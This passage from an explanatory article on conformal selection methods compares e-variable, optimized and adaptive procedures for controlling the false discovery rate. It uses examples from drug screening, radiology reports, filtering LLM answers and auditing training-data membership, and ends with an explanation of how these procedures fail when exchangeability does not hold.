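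E-variables also reduce power. Each calibration null that scores at least as high as the candidate adds at least s to the sum, so e cannot exceed 1/p for the clipped p-value. At any level fixed in advance, e-BH therefore selects only candidates that BH would also select, and often fewer of them. To limit the loss, Zhu and Simeone raise the model's odds to a large exponent, 50 in their main tests on real data, which makes the best candidates stand out. A user has to fix this exponent beforehand, like any other part of the score.

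One test used 58,000 sensor readings and required every list to cover at least a tenth of the pool. The e-variable method met this requirement in every run, while a version that split the calibration data often missed it. On a dataset of 6,598 molecular shapes, ordinary conformal selection missed the same target in a fair number of runs. The e-variable method always met it, but with more errors in some batches.

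The compound shortlist could benefit most, because a budget often fixes the number of assays and the laboratory wants to know what error level that number implies. A bound with stated confidence supports a list offered as evidence better than an error level that is right only on average.

### Choosing or training the score on the same data

*Optimized Conformal Selection* (Bai and Jin, 2024) lets the data determine the score, as long as the choice treats the calibration examples and the candidate under test alike. It adapts the method that repairs BH for weighted p-values. For each candidate, the procedure treats it as one more calibration null, runs BH on the others once with each available score, and keeps the score that gives the longest list. It then computes the candidate's p-value with that score and prunes the results as in weighted selection.

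Swapping the candidate with a calibration null would not change which score is chosen. If the candidate is a null, its rank therefore remains uniform, and the FDR stays at or below q. In large samples, the method finds about as many targets as ordinary selection would with the score that gives the longest list.

Bai and Jin tested this on five drug-discovery datasets of 902 to 17,180 molecules, with up to 17 pre-trained models to choose from. Choosing the score that gave the longest list pushed the FDR well above the limit. Their method stayed within the limit and found more targets than the other valid approaches, which picked a score at random or set aside part of the calibration data to choose one.

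A second procedure trains the model on all the labelled data and on the candidates, all of which it labels as nulls. This label is wrong for targets but correct for nulls, which are the only candidates that can become false picks. To stop the model from repeating a label it was given, the procedure scores each item with a model trained on all the other items.

With 400 labelled radiology reports and 100 new ones, this means training 500 models. The computation takes minutes because these models are only the small predictors. The ordinary method trained on 250 of the labelled reports and calibrated on the other 150. The method that uses all 400 for both purposes found clearly more of the acceptable reports with each of three classifiers.

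The main drawback compared with splitting the data is the extra computation. Choosing among three model types raises the number of models from 500 to 1,500. Training one model on everything is also valid, but may find fewer targets. Power also falls when the pool is large relative to the labelled data, because the model then trains on many targets with the wrong label. Adding only one candidate at a time avoids this, but requires 40,100 models in the radiology example.

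The FDR remains an average, and the user still has to fix q in advance. This remedy is most useful for compound shortlists, because chemists have many pre-trained models and seldom know which will rank a new library best.

### Learning while the selection is under way

Adaptive conformal selection, which Gui, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *ACS*, propose, lets an analyst retrain the model during the selection itself. It mixes the calibration examples with the candidates and removes items one at a time, starting with the least promising. Each removed calibration example becomes available for training, and the new model re-ranks whatever remains. After every removal, the method estimates the share of errors among the remaining candidates as

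m/(n + 1) × (1 + calibration nulls remaining) / (candidates remaining).

It stops as soon as this estimate is at or below q and selects the remaining candidates. If the analyst never changes the ranking, the result is the same as with ordinary conformal selection.

The analyst may use the features of all remaining items, the labels of all calibration targets, and the numbers of calibration nulls and candidates that remain. Only the information about which remaining items are calibration nulls and which are candidates is hidden. An analyst who had it could remove the calibration nulls first, which would lower the estimate without removing any errors from the list.

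As long as the procedure can't tell calibration nulls from candidate nulls, each remaining null is equally likely to be removed next. Suppose 20 calibration nulls and 40 candidate nulls remain. The proof tracks the number of candidate nulls divided by one plus the number of calibration nulls, which is 40/(1 + 20), or 1.905. With probability 1/3, the next null removed is a calibration null and the ratio rises to 40/(1 + 19), or 2. With probability 2/3, it is a candidate and the ratio falls to 39/(1 + 20), or 1.857. The average is again 1.905. No rule for re-ranking or stopping can raise the ratio on average, and this keeps the FDR within q.

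Gui and colleagues tested the method on CoQA reading-comprehension questions, with answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat. Each of the 200 runs used 1,000 new questions and 100, 500 or 1,000 reference questions. At q = 0.10, both ACS and ordinary selection kept the FDR within the limit. ACS found substantially more of the acceptable answers with all three classifiers. The gain was largest with 100 reference questions and an XGBoost classifier, which needs a lot of data.

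The setup of the comparison favours ACS, because both methods started with a predictor trained on only a tenth of the reference questions. With 100 questions, ordinary selection ranked the answers with a model trained on ten examples, while ACS could keep learning from the 70 in the calibration set. The original experiments on Conformal Alignment used only 30% of the questions for calibration, and the gain from ACS would probably be smaller against a split like that. Bai and Jin also report that ACS can find fewer targets than their own methods.

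In a further version, people label the answers that the method has removed, and the model also learns from those labels. This raised the power again, especially when there were few reference questions. This version suits a deployed answer filter, where people may have to check the withheld answers anyway. But people have to supply the labels while the selection is running, and the method needs the whole batch at the start, so it does not work for a chat service that answers questions one by one.

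An analyst can also re-rank candidates for variety. In a test with 225 candidate drug–receptor pairs, the selected molecules were less similar to one another than under ordinary selection.

### Why none of them repairs a poor comparison

All four remedies require the nulls among the candidates to be exchangeable with the calibration nulls. The data in hand cannot confirm this, because nobody knows which candidates are nulls. The requirement fails, for example, when the auditor calibrates on 999 recent articles and then tests the publisher's 1,000 old ones, none of which the developer used.

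Song and colleagues' simulation uses only the numbers 999 and 1,000, so the bound doesn't depend on the articles. With T = 0.14, the bound allows about 24 false picks at the strictest cut-offs. If 240 old articles have a lower perplexity than every recent one, the auditor can state with 90% confidence that at most 10% of those 240 picks are false, even though all of them are.

With e-variables, how far the error can exceed the declared level depends on the size of the scores. If old non-members score twice as high on average as the recent ones, their e-values average about two instead of one. The average ratio of the FDP to the declared level can then reach two, so a declared level of 10% may mean an error rate of 20%.

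ACS would remove mostly recent articles at first, because they look less like training data. Suppose it has removed 920 recent articles and 200 old ones. That leaves 79 recent and 800 old articles, so the estimated share of errors is (79 + 1)/800, or 10%. At q = 0.10 the method stops and wrongly lists all 800 old articles.

Optimized selection can make the problem worse. It searches for the score that gives the longest list, so when the calibration texts are recent and the candidates are old, it will tend to choose one that mainly measures age.
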